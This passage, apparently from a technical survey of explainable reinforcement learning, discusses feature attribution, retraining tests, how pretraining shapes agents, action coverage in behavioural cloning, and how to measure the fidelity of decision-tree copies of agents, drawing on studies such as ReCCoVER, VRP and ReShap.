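At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes, so the sign affects the car's action but not its return. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. The reward is -1 for each move and +10 for arriving, so the car's return is 9 if it uses the sign and 4 on average if it guesses. Direction and distance together account for the difference of 5.

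The value prediction is close to what someone could guess from the sign. A right arrow means the car is at the first junction, where the return is 8, slightly below the average of 8.5.

Confusing these questions can lead to a wrong diagnosis. When a perfect noughts-and-crosses agent plays a perfect opponent, every game is a draw, so the agent's value network predicts the same value for every position. SHAP therefore gives no square any credit for the prediction, even when the agent must block the opponent's row to avoid losing. A developer who saw this result might conclude that the agent ignores the board.

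A developer can find out whether an agent uses a feature by explaining the agent's actions. Explaining the return is better for finding out whether using the feature helps the agent. Neither explanation shows what would happen without the feature, because, as Beechey and colleagues point out, Shapley values don't identify causes.

### Scrambling a feature and retraining without it

A developer can check whether a trained agent depends on a hand-crafted feature by scrambling the feature, for example by replacing its value with one from a random moment in other episodes, and measuring the return. To check whether an agent can learn the task without the feature, the developer can remove it and train new agents.

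| Return after scrambling | Return after retraining without it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The feature supplies needed information |
| Falls | Stays the same | The agent depends on it, but other inputs can replace it |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The feature is unnecessary |
| Stays the same | Falls | The feature helped only during learning, or the new training went badly |

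The Pong agents that relied on the opponent's paddle belong in the second row, since agents can learn to use the ball instead.

The results can also differ because scrambling may create impossible states, such as a ball next to a wall with a reported distance of ten metres from it, and the agent may fail because it has never seen anything like them. Scrambling only one of two duplicate features causes the same problem, so it is better to scramble both together. Replacing a feature with zero is risky because zero often means something, such as contact with an obstacle.

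Retraining avoids impossible states but produces a different agent, which is why Beechey and colleagues reject it as a way to calculate Shapley values. The new agent solves a different problem, and if the original was far from optimal, the new one may not resemble it at all. The old settings may also work poorly with the new inputs.

In the diploma thesis *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Stieger (2025) retrained DQN and PPO agents without the features ranked lowest by two explanation methods, decision trees and feature attribution. In CartPole, the decision trees ranked the cart's position last, and agents retrained without it did at least as well as the originals. Feature attribution ranked position first and the pole's angle last. Without the angle, the DQN agents failed but the PPO agents still nearly always succeeded, so whether a feature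 is necessary can depend on the algorithm.

The angle may rank low because the attribution method multiplies each input by the network's sensitivity to it. A good agent keeps the pole almost upright, so the angle stays close to zero and its attribution is small even if the agent depends on it heavily.

In LunarLander, the attributions worked better than the trees. Over both tasks, agents retrained using the sum of the two methods' scores solved 68% of episodes, compared with 58% using attributions alone and 45% using trees alone. However, the combination did slightly worse than the trees in CartPole, and two tasks are too few to recommend it in general.

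How often something appears in an explanation is also a poor guide to how much removing it would affect the agent's performance. *Prism* (2026) groups the positions that a Go-playing agent encounters into "concepts" and replaces the agent's moves with random ones whenever a given concept applies. Disrupting the most common concept, which covered 33% of positions, lowered the win rate by only 9 percentage points, while disrupting another that covered 15% lowered it by 48 points. These concepts aren't input features, but a feature that appears in only one rule could easily have a large effect too if that rule handles emergencies.

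### ReCCoVER

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, combine changes to a feature with retraining, and apply the test to individual states. They want to find correlations that an agent relies on and that could break after release. The method works as follows:

1. Find critical states, where the agent's value estimate is higher than in any state it can reach in one step. These are usually moments just before a large reward.
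2. Train a single network to play with different subsets of the features. Each episode hides all features outside a randomly chosen subset, and the network also receives a list of which ones it can see. This gives a separate policy for each subset.
3. In each critical state, set one feature to a different value. Keep the altered state only if it is rare in the agent's recorded experience. At the threshold in the experiments, this means at most one occurrence.
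4. Run the original agent and the subset policies from the altered state for a few steps.
5. Flag the state if a subset policy does much better than the agent. If they all do badly, the change has probably just made the task too hard.

A person then examines the flagged states, decides where the agent should use different features, and retrains it.

Gajcin and Dusparic first tested this on a taxi task with an added feature, a passenger description strongly correlated with the destination. They made an agent rely on the description by randomising the destination input during training. ReCCoVER found 16 critical states and tried about nine changes in each. It flagged four states, all with the taxi about to drop off the passenger. When the destination changed but the description didn't, the agent failed, while a policy that couldn't see the description succeeded. ReCCoVER didn't flag any pick-ups,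 for which the destination is irrelevant.

In the second task, a car approaches a traffic light behind another vehicle. The researchers randomised the light's colour in training, so the agent learned to copy the vehicle ahead. ReCCoVER found two critical states and flagged one, in which the light was red but the vehicle ahead drove on. A policy without access to the other vehicle's action stopped correctly. The agent still needs that information in other states to avoid a collision, so a single list of useful features for the whole task would not have revealed the problem.

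After the researchers retrained the agents with the suggested features in the relevant states, ReCCoVER flagged nothing in either task. But in the traffic task, they also changed the training environment so that the vehicle ahead sometimes broke the rules. That change alone might have fixed the agent.

The experiments show that the method can find a reliance planted on purpose, which is easier than finding an unknown one. Gajcin and Dusparic tried only four of the 32 possible feature subsets for the taxi and three of 64 for the car, and they chose them knowing what the fault was. With 20 features, there would be about a million subsets to train. The way the method chooses critical states also makes it weaker for debugging, because a state just before a likely crash has a low value and may never be examined.

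### Velocity inputs in a climate model

In the master's project *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning*, Wolf (2022) used attributions to check whether agents used newly added features. In a simple model of the climate and economy, the agents could slow economic growth, make renewable energy cheaper, do both or do neither. Their inputs were atmospheric carbon, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy. Wolf added a velocity for each, because the same levels can call for different policies depending on how they are changing.

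SHAP showed that the velocities strongly influenced the agents. For A2C and PPO, they influenced the choice of action more than the original inputs did. But the share of training episodes that reached a sustainable future did not rise for every algorithm:

| Algorithm | Original inputs | With velocities |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 59% | 64% |
| Extended DQN | 65% | 67% |
| A2C | 12% | 32% |
| PPO | 60% | 39% |

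PPO's average reward also fell, from about 400 to 280, even though the agent used the new velocity inputs heavily. Wolf suspects this happened because PPO's settings were tuned for the original three inputs. Retuning PPO with the velocities included would test this.

The attributions varied greatly between agents, but some of this variation may come from the method. For the two DQN agents, Wolf explained only a value prediction, the highest Q-value. For A2C and PPO, Wolf also explained the action. Each agent was explained on states from its own episodes, and the plots show only the best of three seeds, so it is unclear how much the algorithms themselves differ in their use of velocity.

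There may also be a mistake in the velocity feature. In the published formula, each velocity is the current rate of change plus the previous velocity. Read literally, this adds up all the rates since the start of the episode, which gives roughly the total change so far. Because the episodes start from similar levels, the feature would nearly duplicate the original input. The code may differ from the formula, but SHAP couldn't have revealed a mistake in the calculation, since it measures the influence of whatever number the agent receives. Such a mistake would show up if the developer printed the feature for a few steps and compared it with a hand calculation.

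### Removing sensors from a building controller

Stieger also studied a PPO agent that uses 37 inputs to control the heating, ventilation and air conditioning of a simulated office building. Both attributions and decision trees ranked carbon dioxide levels as most important, probably because these levels indicate which rooms are occupied.

Stieger kept the nine most important sensors and set all other inputs to their long-term averages. This cut the number of sensors by more than 70%. Over the final year of records, the agent chose the same control strategy as before 97% of the time. Its temperature settings differed by about 0.75 °C on average and its humidity settings by 3.4 percentage points.

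The result shows that the trained agent barely reacts to most of its inputs in ordinary conditions, which is useful to know before buying sensors, but it doesn't show that the building would run equally well without those inputs. Stieger had no access to the simulation, so the reduced controller never ran the building, and its effects on energy use and comfort are unknown. The comparison also used only states that the original controller had produced, and the reduced controller, like other copied policies, could drift into different ones.

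An average over a year can also hide rare failures, since the 3% of disagreements might all fall in the same heatwave. Carbon dioxide is itself a possible shortcut for occupancy, because opening a window lowers the level even when the room is full. Before removing any sensors, a developer with access to the simulation should retrain the controller on the nine inputs and test it with open windows and in extreme weather.

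## Finding what pretraining leaves in the final agent

An agent may also depend on an input, or ignore one, because of something it learned in pretraining. Examining only the final agent won't show whether this is the case, because pretraining and reinforcement learning both shaped its weights.

### What pretraining can pass on

Pretraining can supply the agent's encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into a short list of numbers. Developers often reuse an encoder from another task. Pretraining on recorded behaviour can also teach the whole policy to imitate the recordings. Pretraining can limit what the agent tries, because an agent that almost never takes an action can't learn whether that action leads to reward.

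Suppose the corridor agent learned from recordings of people who always took the coin, and it still takes the coin after reinforcement learning:

| What pretraining left | What the developer would observe |
|---|---|
| A way of seeing | The encoder's output contains little information about the chest, and moving the chest doesn't change the agent's action |
| A way of acting | The agent takes the coin from its first episode, and still does in layouts where both choices are worth the same |
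| A limit on what it tries | The training log contains almost no walks to the chest, and forcing the agent to walk there earns more |

One agent can show all of these. To separate them, the developer can keep the pretrained encoder, replace the layers after it with randomly initialized ones and repeat the reinforcement learning. If the agent now goes to the chest, the encoder wasn't the problem.

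### Comparing four networks

The developer needs four networks with the same architecture: a random one, the pretrained one, the fine-tuned agent, and an agent trained from scratch with the same reinforcement learning settings. The table shows where a dependence on some feature probably came from, given which networks have it:

| Random | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | From scratch | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
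| No | Yes | Yes | No | Pretraining |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | Reinforcement learning |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Either one would have been enough |
| No | No | Yes | No | The combination, or chance |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The architecture or the explanation method |

Several seeds per network are needed to rule out chance. The random network matters because some measures hardly distinguish it from a trained one. One such measure is the accuracy of a probe, a small model trained to predict some property of the input from a network's internal values. Voita and Titov (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* that this accuracy may be little better for a pretrained network than for a random one.

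As in any comparison of agents, the developer should explain all four networks on the same states. Taking those states only from the final agent's episodes favours that agent, because it has learned to handle those situations. A network pretrained on human play may respond sensibly to a ball that is almost past the paddle, but a good agent rarely lets that happen, so the comparison would miss that response. It is better to draw equal numbers of states from the recordings and from each network's own episodes, and to report the results separately for each source.

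The choice of states doesn't always matter much. Beylier and colleagues found similar attention profiles whether they used a fixed set of images or sets they regenerated during training.

### Grad-CAM and the Atari agents

de la Cruz, Du and Taylor (2018), in *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made an early comparison of this kind. They recorded a non-expert playing six Atari games, with 10,000 to 22,000 frames per game, and trained a network to predict the player's action from the frames. They then used its weights to start an agent trained with A3C, a relative of A2C in which several copies of the agent play in parallel.

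To see what the networks responded to, they used Grad-CAM, a saliency method for networks that process images in convolutional layers. Such a layer produces a stack of grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern wherever it occurs in the image. If $y$ is the network's score for an action and $M^k_{ij}$ is the value of map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, Grad-CAM computes

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial M^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k M^k\Big)$$

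where $Z$ is the number of positions. The weight $\alpha_k$ measures how much the score would rise if map $k$ became more active, and $L$ is the heatmap.

de la Cruz and colleagues couldn't interpret the standard heatmaps for their agents, so they discarded every map with a negative weight before adding up the rest. This can change the result. Suppose that at one position, a map with weight 0.5 has the value 0.6 and a map with weight −0.4 has the value 1. The standard sum is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the position stays dark. The modified version gives 0.3 and highlights a position that, on balance, counts against the action.

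De la Cruz and colleagues compared a random, a pretrained and a final network on the frames of one episode played by the final agent. In Pong and Breakout, the random network's heatmaps covered large parts of the screen. The pretrained network's heatmaps highlighted the paddles, which makes sense because the paddle moves when the player acts. The final network's heatmaps mostly followed the ball, but in Pong they still faintly highlighted the paddles, which the researchers describe as inherited from pretraining.

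That conclusion requires heatmaps from the fourth network, an agent trained from scratch. They trained such agents as a baseline for the scores but left them out of the heatmap comparison. Beylier and colleagues' Breakout agents learned to attend to the ball and the paddle without any pretraining, and Delfosse and colleagues' Pong agents relied on the opponent's paddle. The faint paddles in the heatmaps may therefore be due to the game rather than the pretraining. The networks may also have chosen different actions on the same frame, in which case their heatmaps don't explain the same decision.

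Over the whole of training, pretraining raised the total reward by 33% in Ms. Pac-Man but lowered it by 18% in Asterix. A second version of A3C, which rescaled values instead of clipping rewards, collected about 3% less reward in Asterix with pretraining than without it. The pretrained agent still collected 15% more than an agent with neither pretraining nor rescaling.

De la Cruz and colleagues also tried reusing only the lower layers, which transfers the learned visual features without the imitated policy. In Breakout and Space Invaders, this worked about as well as reusing all the layers, so the imitated policy probably added little in those games.

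### When the same encoder helps one algorithm and not another

In *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning*, Hung, Dong and colleagues (2026) used two algorithms, PPO and EXPO, to compare encoders for a simulated robot arm. EXPO generates candidate actions with a policy trained by imitation, adjusts them slightly and takes the one with the highest value, as estimated by a network called the critic.

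Their own method, VRP, pretrains the encoder by learning action values from successful demonstrations. It also makes the critic rate the demonstrators' actions above others. The table gives success rates with PPO, averaged over three seeds. It also shows how well a linear probe of the pretrained encoder could predict the orientation of a square nut relative to the gripper, where 1 would be perfect:

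| Encoder's pretraining | Orientation probe ($R^2$) | Fitting the nut on a peg | Average of three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 64.2% | 86.4% |
| Imitating demonstrations | 0.50 | 86.7% | 94.0% |
| Ordering video frames in time | 0.60 | 75.4% | 89.6% |
| Photographs (DINOv2) | 0.60 | 81.3% | 90.6% |
| VRP | 0.81 | 93.8% | 96.8% |

Every pretrained encoder beat the random one on average. With EXPO, the encoders pretrained on imitation, frame order or photographs did about as well as the random one or worse, while VRP raised the average on these three tasks from 90.6% to 97.8%. A developer who tested the imitation encoder only with EXPO would conclude that pretraining doesn't help, even though the same encoder does help with PPO.

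Hung and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from which losses train the encoder. In PPO, the policy and value losses both train it, so features that predict a demonstrator's action are immediately useful. In EXPO, only the critic's loss trains it, and the critic needs features that capture how different actions affect the return.

The explanation is plausible, but another of their results doesn't fit it well. With EXPO, they transferred VRP's encoder together with the first layer of its critic. When they transferred the encoder alone, success fell to 91%, the same as with no pretraining. If the explanation were complete, features learned from action values should have helped the critic by themselves. A more direct test would be to train PPO with the policy loss blocked from reaching the encoder and see whether the imitation encoder still helps.

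The PPO results are also uncertain. Nearly all of VRP's average gain comes from the nut task, where the random encoder's success rate has a standard error of 16.5 points, so its three runs must have differed widely. The "random" encoder was also no longer random when PPO began, because every agent first had 50,000 steps of imitation learning.

### Do the attention maps explain the gain?

Hung and colleagues also made Grad-CAM maps for the nut task. VRP's maps highlight the nut and its contact with the gripper, then the peg as the arm aims for it. DINOv2's maps spread over all the objects. The imitation encoder's maps also highlight the nut, but the probe could recover little more about the nut's orientation from that encoder than from a random one. The maps therefore don't establish that VRP works because it attends to the right things.

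The maps aren't directly comparable because each explains a different output. VRP's map explains an action value, the imitation encoder's map explains a predicted action, and DINOv2's map explains the output of a probe for the object's position and orientation. The maps also show the encoders before reinforcement learning, so they can't reveal what remained in the final agents.

Probe scores don't fully explain the gain either. With PPO, the imitation encoder did better on the nut task than two encoders with higher scores.

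In another test, they took pairs of states and replaced either the encoded image or the robot's own position readings in one state with those from the other. They then measured how far the critic's value for the first state moved toward its value for the second. If the two states have values of 2 and 6, and swapping the image moves the first value to 4, the image's score is 0.5. For VRP's critic, the score was 0.53 for the image and 0.35 for the position readings. For a critic trained on the same demonstrations without the extra ranking loss, the scores were 0.09 and 0.90. In successful demonstrations, the arm's position alone indicates how far the task has progressed, so the second critic could nearly ignore the image.

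Swapping inputs gives better evidence of what the critic uses than a heatmap does, though a swapped state may be physically impossible because the arm's position readings and the image disagree. But it doesn't show what helps the final agent. With an encoder pretrained on EXPO's own objective, the critic relied mostly on position readings (0.62, against 0.33 for the image), yet that encoder came second with PPO, at 95.7%.

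To find out whether attention to the nut and the peg matters, a developer could make maps of the same output for all the final agents. If the maps also highlight the nut and the peg for successful agents trained from scratch, this attention probably develops as agents learn the task, with or without pretraining. Changing the nut's appearance would then show which agents depend on its appearance.

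The pretraining data matter as well as the objective. In *Pretraining & Reinforcement Learning*, Kadavath, Paradis and Yao (2021) found that pretraining on photographs helped in only one of three simulated control tasks and lowered the final score in another. Pretraining on images from the task itself, with the network learning to predict which action led from one image to the next, helped in all three.

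### Actions the agent never tries

Behavioural cloning is pretraining by imitation alone. In a small task, the cloned policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\frac{T(s,a)}{T(s)}$$

where $T(s)$ is the number of times the state appears in the recordings and $T(s,a)$ is how often the demonstrator took that action there. If ten people at the start of the corridor all took the coin, the cloned agent walks with probability 0/10 = 0. It will never find the chest, however long it trains, unless the algorithm adds exploration of its own.

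This can happen even if people sometimes walk. If they walk one time in five, the chance that ten recordings all show the coin is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some tasks with too few demonstrations, at least half of all possible datasets produce a cloned policy that never takes an action needed to match the demonstrator. Learning from that policy's own episodes can't fix this, because those episodes contain no information about the missing action.

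They propose allowing for actions the recordings may have missed. With $A$ possible actions, the probability becomes

$$\frac{T(s,a)+1}{T(s)+A}$$

so the corridor agent walks with probability 1/12. The adjustment is largest where recordings are scarce. After a thousand recordings of the coin, the probability would be only about 0.001. Their full method mixes this policy with the ordinary clone so that the pretrained agent performs about as well as before.

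They call this property action coverage. A policy $\pi$ covers a demonstrator $\pi_D$ with parameter $c$ if $\pi(a \mid s) \ge c\,\pi_D(a \mid s)$ for every state and action. At the start of the corridor, if people walk with probability 0.2, the clone has $c = 0$ and the adjusted policy has $c = 0.42$.

A developer rarely knows the demonstrator's true action probabilities but can count actions. For each kind of situation, the developer counts how often each action appears in the recordings, in the pretrained agent's episodes, throughout the reinforcement learning log and in the final agent's episodes. If the agent tried walking thousands of times and then stopped, it learned to avoid walking. If the log contains only three walks in 50,000 episodes, reinforcement learning hardly tested walking, and the developer should make the agent walk and measure the reward. For continuous actions, the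 developer can count how often values fall in each range.

A pretrained agent's score doesn't show how well it can perform after more training. Across 16 simulated robot tasks, Wagenmaker and colleagues' broader policy initially succeeded in 23.5% of attempts, and an ordinary behavioural clone in 22.2%. Each then made 2,000 practice attempts per task, learned action values from the results, and chose the highest-rated of several actions it proposed. Success rose to 63.4% for the broader policy and 36.3% for the clone.

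The broader policy helped through the choices it proposed rather than through better exploration, at least in the one task where the two effects were separated. When the agent learned values from the clone's practice and then chose among the broader policy's proposals, it scored 82.7%, about the same as when it used the broader policy throughout. With this kind of fine-tuning, the final agent can still choose only from what the pretrained policy proposes.

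Language models show a similar limit. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained three versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles, one working forwards, one backwards and one either way at random. All three solved about 80% of the easier puzzles. After reinforcement learning on harder ones, the two models trained on a single strategy levelled off at about 60% and 50%, while the model trained on both reached at least 95% by learning which strategy suited which puzzle. A simple program that labelled each solution as forward or backward was enough to reveal the difference.

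In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a particular film quote. A model that produced the quote 3.5% of the time before this training produced it 99.9% of the time afterwards. One that started at 0.5% reached 10%, and one that never produced it beforehand never learned to. But no single starting probability guarantees success. Another model solved a hard maths problem in 4% of attempts before training and only 10% after training with a reward that depended on the final answer.

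The same model reached 92% when it received partial credit for correct intermediate steps. So if action counts show that an agent never tries something, changing the reward may be enough, without repeating the pretraining. However, when Clay and colleagues first trained the model to avoid the answer, partial credit raised its reward but never led it to the full solution.

### Features that are easy to extract

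Even when the agent tries every action, pretraining can influence which feature it uses to choose between them. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train GPT-2, a small language model, to continue film reviews. The model earned reward for positive text if the prompt had a certain feature and for negative text if it didn't. During training, a second feature, the shortcut, usually appeared alongside the first.

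They measured how easily the pretrained model's internal values revealed each feature by its description length. This is the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's labels with the help of a probe, and it is small if the probe quickly learns to predict them. Dividing the shortcut's length by the wanted feature's gives a ratio below 1 when the shortcut is easier to extract. The last column shows what share of training prompts had to contain the shortcut alone before the model handled such prompts well:

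| Wanted feature | Shortcut | Ratio | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | A dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The word "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| A dash at the start | Even number of spaces | 5.64 | None |

The first and last rows use the same two features with their roles swapped, so some other difference between the tasks is less likely to explain the result. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) had proposed the same two influences, ease of extraction and evidence in the training data, for supervised fine-tuning.

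Breaking a model's dependence on the shortcut doesn't guarantee that it learns the wanted feature. On prompts with only the wanted feature, more evidence clearly helped in just the rating task. In the task with an even number of spaces, a high share of shortcut-only prompts apparently taught the model to write negative text regardless of the prompt. A developer should therefore test each feature without the other. Cruz and colleagues left out runs that failed to learn the basic task, and each of their tasks had only one shortcut.

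No one seems to have directly repeated this experiment with reinforcement learning on a newer model. The closest later test is in image classification. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes networks that learned to tell dogs from cats when the animals' colour was a shortcut. A network without pretraining relied on colour, while one pretrained on photographs that included dogs and cats relied more on the species. So pretraining can protect against a shortcut if it makes the right feature easier to extract.

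*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that as a language model's reward rose, the internal features that grew stronger mostly represented paragraph breaks, formatting and the boundaries between reasoning steps. These features could well be easy to extract, but the correlation doesn't show that the model's answers depended on them, because anything that increases steadily during training will correlate with a rising reward.

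A developer can apply the idea before reinforcement learning starts. If the chest is usually on the right, the developer can measure description lengths for the chest's position and for the right-hand wall in the pretrained encoder, and compare them with those in a random encoder. If the wall is much easier to extract, the developer should plan for many episodes with the chest on the left, because a few may not be enough.

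## What explanation fidelity should measure

A diagnosis based on a decision tree is reliable only to the extent that the tree matches the agent. Researchers usually report this match, called fidelity, as a single percentage. But a tree can have high fidelity and still not reproduce the fault a developer is looking for, so it matters what the percentage measures.

### Action agreement

The usual measure is action agreement, the share of tested states in which a surrogate $\hat\pi$ and the agent's policy $\pi$ choose the same action. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, write it as

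$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\{\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)\}$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the actions match and 0 otherwise. The developer still has to decide which states go into $S$ and what counts as the policy's action. The formula also treats every mismatch as equally serious.

The states usually come from the agent's own episodes. They should be new episodes, because a tree with no size limit can memorise the records it was fitted to. Even new episodes from a skilled agent contain few emergencies, so the score is weak evidence of how well the copy matches the agent in an emergency.

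Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *BET*, measured both agreement and return for several kinds of copy. BET is their own method, which groups states around representative examples. The table gives some of their results for two DQN agents:

| Copy | Agreement, Lunar Lander | Return | Agreement, Flappy Bird | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | | 283.3 | | 24.8 |
| CART | 71.3% | −309.7 | 90.2% | −4.9 |
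| DAgger | 58.4% | 25.6 | 80.0% | 18.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.1% | −190.8 | 96.9% | 14.1 |
| Boosted trees | 74.7% | 223.3 | 95.0% | 8.0 |
| BET | 78.9% | 282.6 | 99.6% | 24.5 |

In both games, the DAgger copy agrees with the agent less often than the CART copy but plays much better. This is likely because the extra states DAgger adds help the copy recover from mistakes but use up splits it could have used to match the agent more closely on its usual path.

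When the policy is random, it is better to measure fidelity by comparing action probabilities than by counting how often the actions match. Suppose an agent turns left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. A perfect copy that draws its own actions with the same probabilities will match the agent only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time, while a worse copy that always turns left will match it 60% of the time.

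Continuous actions rarely match exactly, so counting matches is not useful. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) instead reports the mean squared error between the agent's torque and the tree's, along with $R^2$, the average return and the share of episodes in which the tree keeps its balance for 1,000 steps. It helps to state which definition of $R^2$ is used, because they can give different values. For example, a copy that always applies half the agent's torque has a squared correlation of 1, though it may apply too little torque to keep its balance. If $R^2$ means the share of variance explained, the same copy scores 0.75 when the agent's torques average zero.

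### High scores from poor copies

If an agent drives straight on in 90% of states and brakes in the other 10%, a copy that always drives straight on agrees with it in 90% of states but never brakes. Some papers also report an F1 score, which combines how often a predicted action is right with how many of its occurrences the copy finds. The score is computed for each action and then averaged. The constant copy still gets 0.85 if the average is weighted by how common each action is, but 0.47 if both actions count equally. The simplest safeguard is to report agreement separately for each action, along with the score of the best constant copy. In this example, a copy with 95% agreement is halfway between the constant copy and a perfect one.

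Small error rates also add up over an episode. If a copy agrees with the agent 99% of the time at each of 100 steps, and the steps are independent, only $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ of episodes contain no disagreement. Raising that to 90% would require about 99.9% agreement per step. Real disagreements tend to cluster, so the share of episodes without one could be much higher than 37%. If all the disagreements fell in one episode out of 100, the other 99 would match perfectly. A developer can count the episodes without a disagreement and, for the rest, record when the first disagreement occurs.

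The treasure grid shows how a very accurate copy can lead to the wrong diagnosis. Suppose the small and large treasures are always on opposite sides of the agent, at distances that vary between episodes but are never equal. As before, the short-sighted agent goes to the large treasure only if that treasure is at most one step further away than the small one.

Suppose a developer copies this agent with a single rule, "go to the nearest treasure". The rule and the agent disagree only when the large treasure is exactly one step further away. In those episodes they disagree once, at the start, because after the agent's first step the large treasure is the nearer one. If 40 of 1,000 visited states are starts of this kind, the rule and the agent agree in 96% of the states.

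Those 40 states are the only ones in which the agent shows that it prefers a larger reward. "Go to the nearest treasure" is what the agent trained on clipped rewards does, so a developer who trusted the copy would search the training code for reward clipping and leave the discount factor alone.

Testing agreement on changed states would catch this. The developer takes the recorded states, moves the large treasure to one step further away than the small one, and runs both the agent and the copy. The agent goes to the large treasure every time and the copy never does, so agreement is 0%. Many changes won't alter the action of either the agent or the copy, and including them can inflate the agreement score. The developer learns more by taking only the changes that alter the agent's action and counting how often the copy switches to the same new action. The developer should also count how often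 the copy switches when the agent doesn't.

### Counting the cost of each mistake

Agreement can be weighted so that costly mistakes count for more. With a weight $w(s)$ for each state, it becomes

$$F_w = \frac{\sum_s w(s)\,\mathbb{1}\{\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)\}}{\sum_s w(s)}$$

The corridor runner jumps over pits and jumps for coins. Weighting states as VIPER does cuts its agreement with the tree that walks into every pit from 95% to 16%, and raises its agreement with the tree that ignores coins from 80% to 97%.

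VIPER's weight is the gap between the best and worst actions, but a copy's typical mistake may be much milder than the worst action. If three actions are worth 10, 9.9 and 0, and the copy takes the one worth 9.9, the weight is 10 but the mistake costs only 0.1. The actual cost of a disagreement is

$$c(s) = Q^\pi(s, \pi(s)) - Q^\pi(s, \hat\pi(s))$$

A developer with a simulator can estimate this as a counterfactual outcome.

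The values of $c(s)$ also explain why agreement and return can diverge. If the agent always takes the same action in a given state, the return a copy loses, in expectation, equals the discounted sum of $c(s)$ over the states in the copy's own episodes. Agreement measured on the agent's episodes doesn't account for the size of $c(s)$, and it leaves out many of the states where the copy loses return. $c(s)$ is negative when the copy's action is better than the agent's.

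Evidence that the choice of weights matters comes from robots trained to imitate demonstrations, which is much the same problem as copying an agent. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, call a state critical if a small error there could make the task fail. They freeze a trained robot policy and train an adversary to disturb its actions slightly so that it fails. A second network, $\bar Q$, learns how likely failure is after each action, with higher values for worse outcomes. If $a_E$ is the demonstrator's action and $\delta$ is a disturbance within the allowed limit, the criticality of a state is

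$$C(s) = \max_{\delta}\, \bar Q(s, a_E + \delta) - \bar Q(s, a_E)$$

When a robot arm picked up a hammer, criticality peaked just before the grasp, as the gripper lined up with the handle. Measures based on ordinary action values peaked later, once the robot was touching objects. Weighting the training data by criticality raised the success rate on a cube-stacking task from 68% to 91%. Weighting it by the gap between the best and average action values raised the rate to 74%. Over four tasks, the average success rate rose from 48.5% to 61.5% with criticality and fell to 46.0% with the value gap.

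Weighting didn't help on a peg-insertion task, where success was 26% without weights and 25% with them, apparently because the original policy was already accurate in the critical states. Ciftci and colleagues also used criticality to train copies rather than to score them. Estimating criticality takes extra practice in a simulator or on the robot. For debugging, though, weights based on real task success have an advantage over weights based on the agent's own value estimates, because those estimates may contain the fault.

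As with VIPER, the unweighted version is still needed to catch odd habits that cost little.

### ReShap

Qian and colleagues trained DQN, PPO and A2C agents on LunarLander and on two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. To copy the agents, they recorded 1,000 episodes and fitted a decision tree, a logistic regression and a linear regression to every recorded state and action. For LunarLander, the copies received eight physical quantities, such as the lander's speed and angle. For the Atari games, they received 16 numbers that a neural network had extracted from the screen. The method also produces SHAP values for each state but doesn't use them to fit the copies.

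The table shows each copy's return as a percentage of the agent's:

| Task and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | About 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | About 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | About 0% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | About 0% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |
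| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |

Linear regression does badly because it predicts the action's number and rounds it. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. When left and right are both likely choices, the copy may predict a number near 2 and fire the main engine.

The table has no A2C results for the Atari games because each agent always took the same action. In Ms. Pac-Man, all 173,506 recorded actions were action 8, and in Road Runner, all 278,159 were action 4. Any copy can match such an agent perfectly, so Qian and colleagues rightly say that these results are uninformative. An earlier paper on the method, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026), discussed A2C copies for the same two games as ordinary results,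 though its A2C agents may have been different.

The repeated action matters more to a developer than any explanation of it. The recordings used the policy without randomness, so the A2C agents may have varied their actions during training, when they sampled them. Rerunning the agents with sampling would test this. If they still repeat one action, the policy has probably collapsed, and the learning curve should show when.

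On LunarLander with DQN, agreement and return rank the two copies of the agent in opposite orders. The tree agreed with the agent in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return, while logistic regression agreed in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of the agent's return. Qian and Zhao saw the same pattern earlier. Their logistic copy of a PPO agent playing Ms. Pac-Man had 82.9% agreement but a poor return, while their tree copy of a DQN agent playing Road Runner had 54.7% agreement and outscored the agent.

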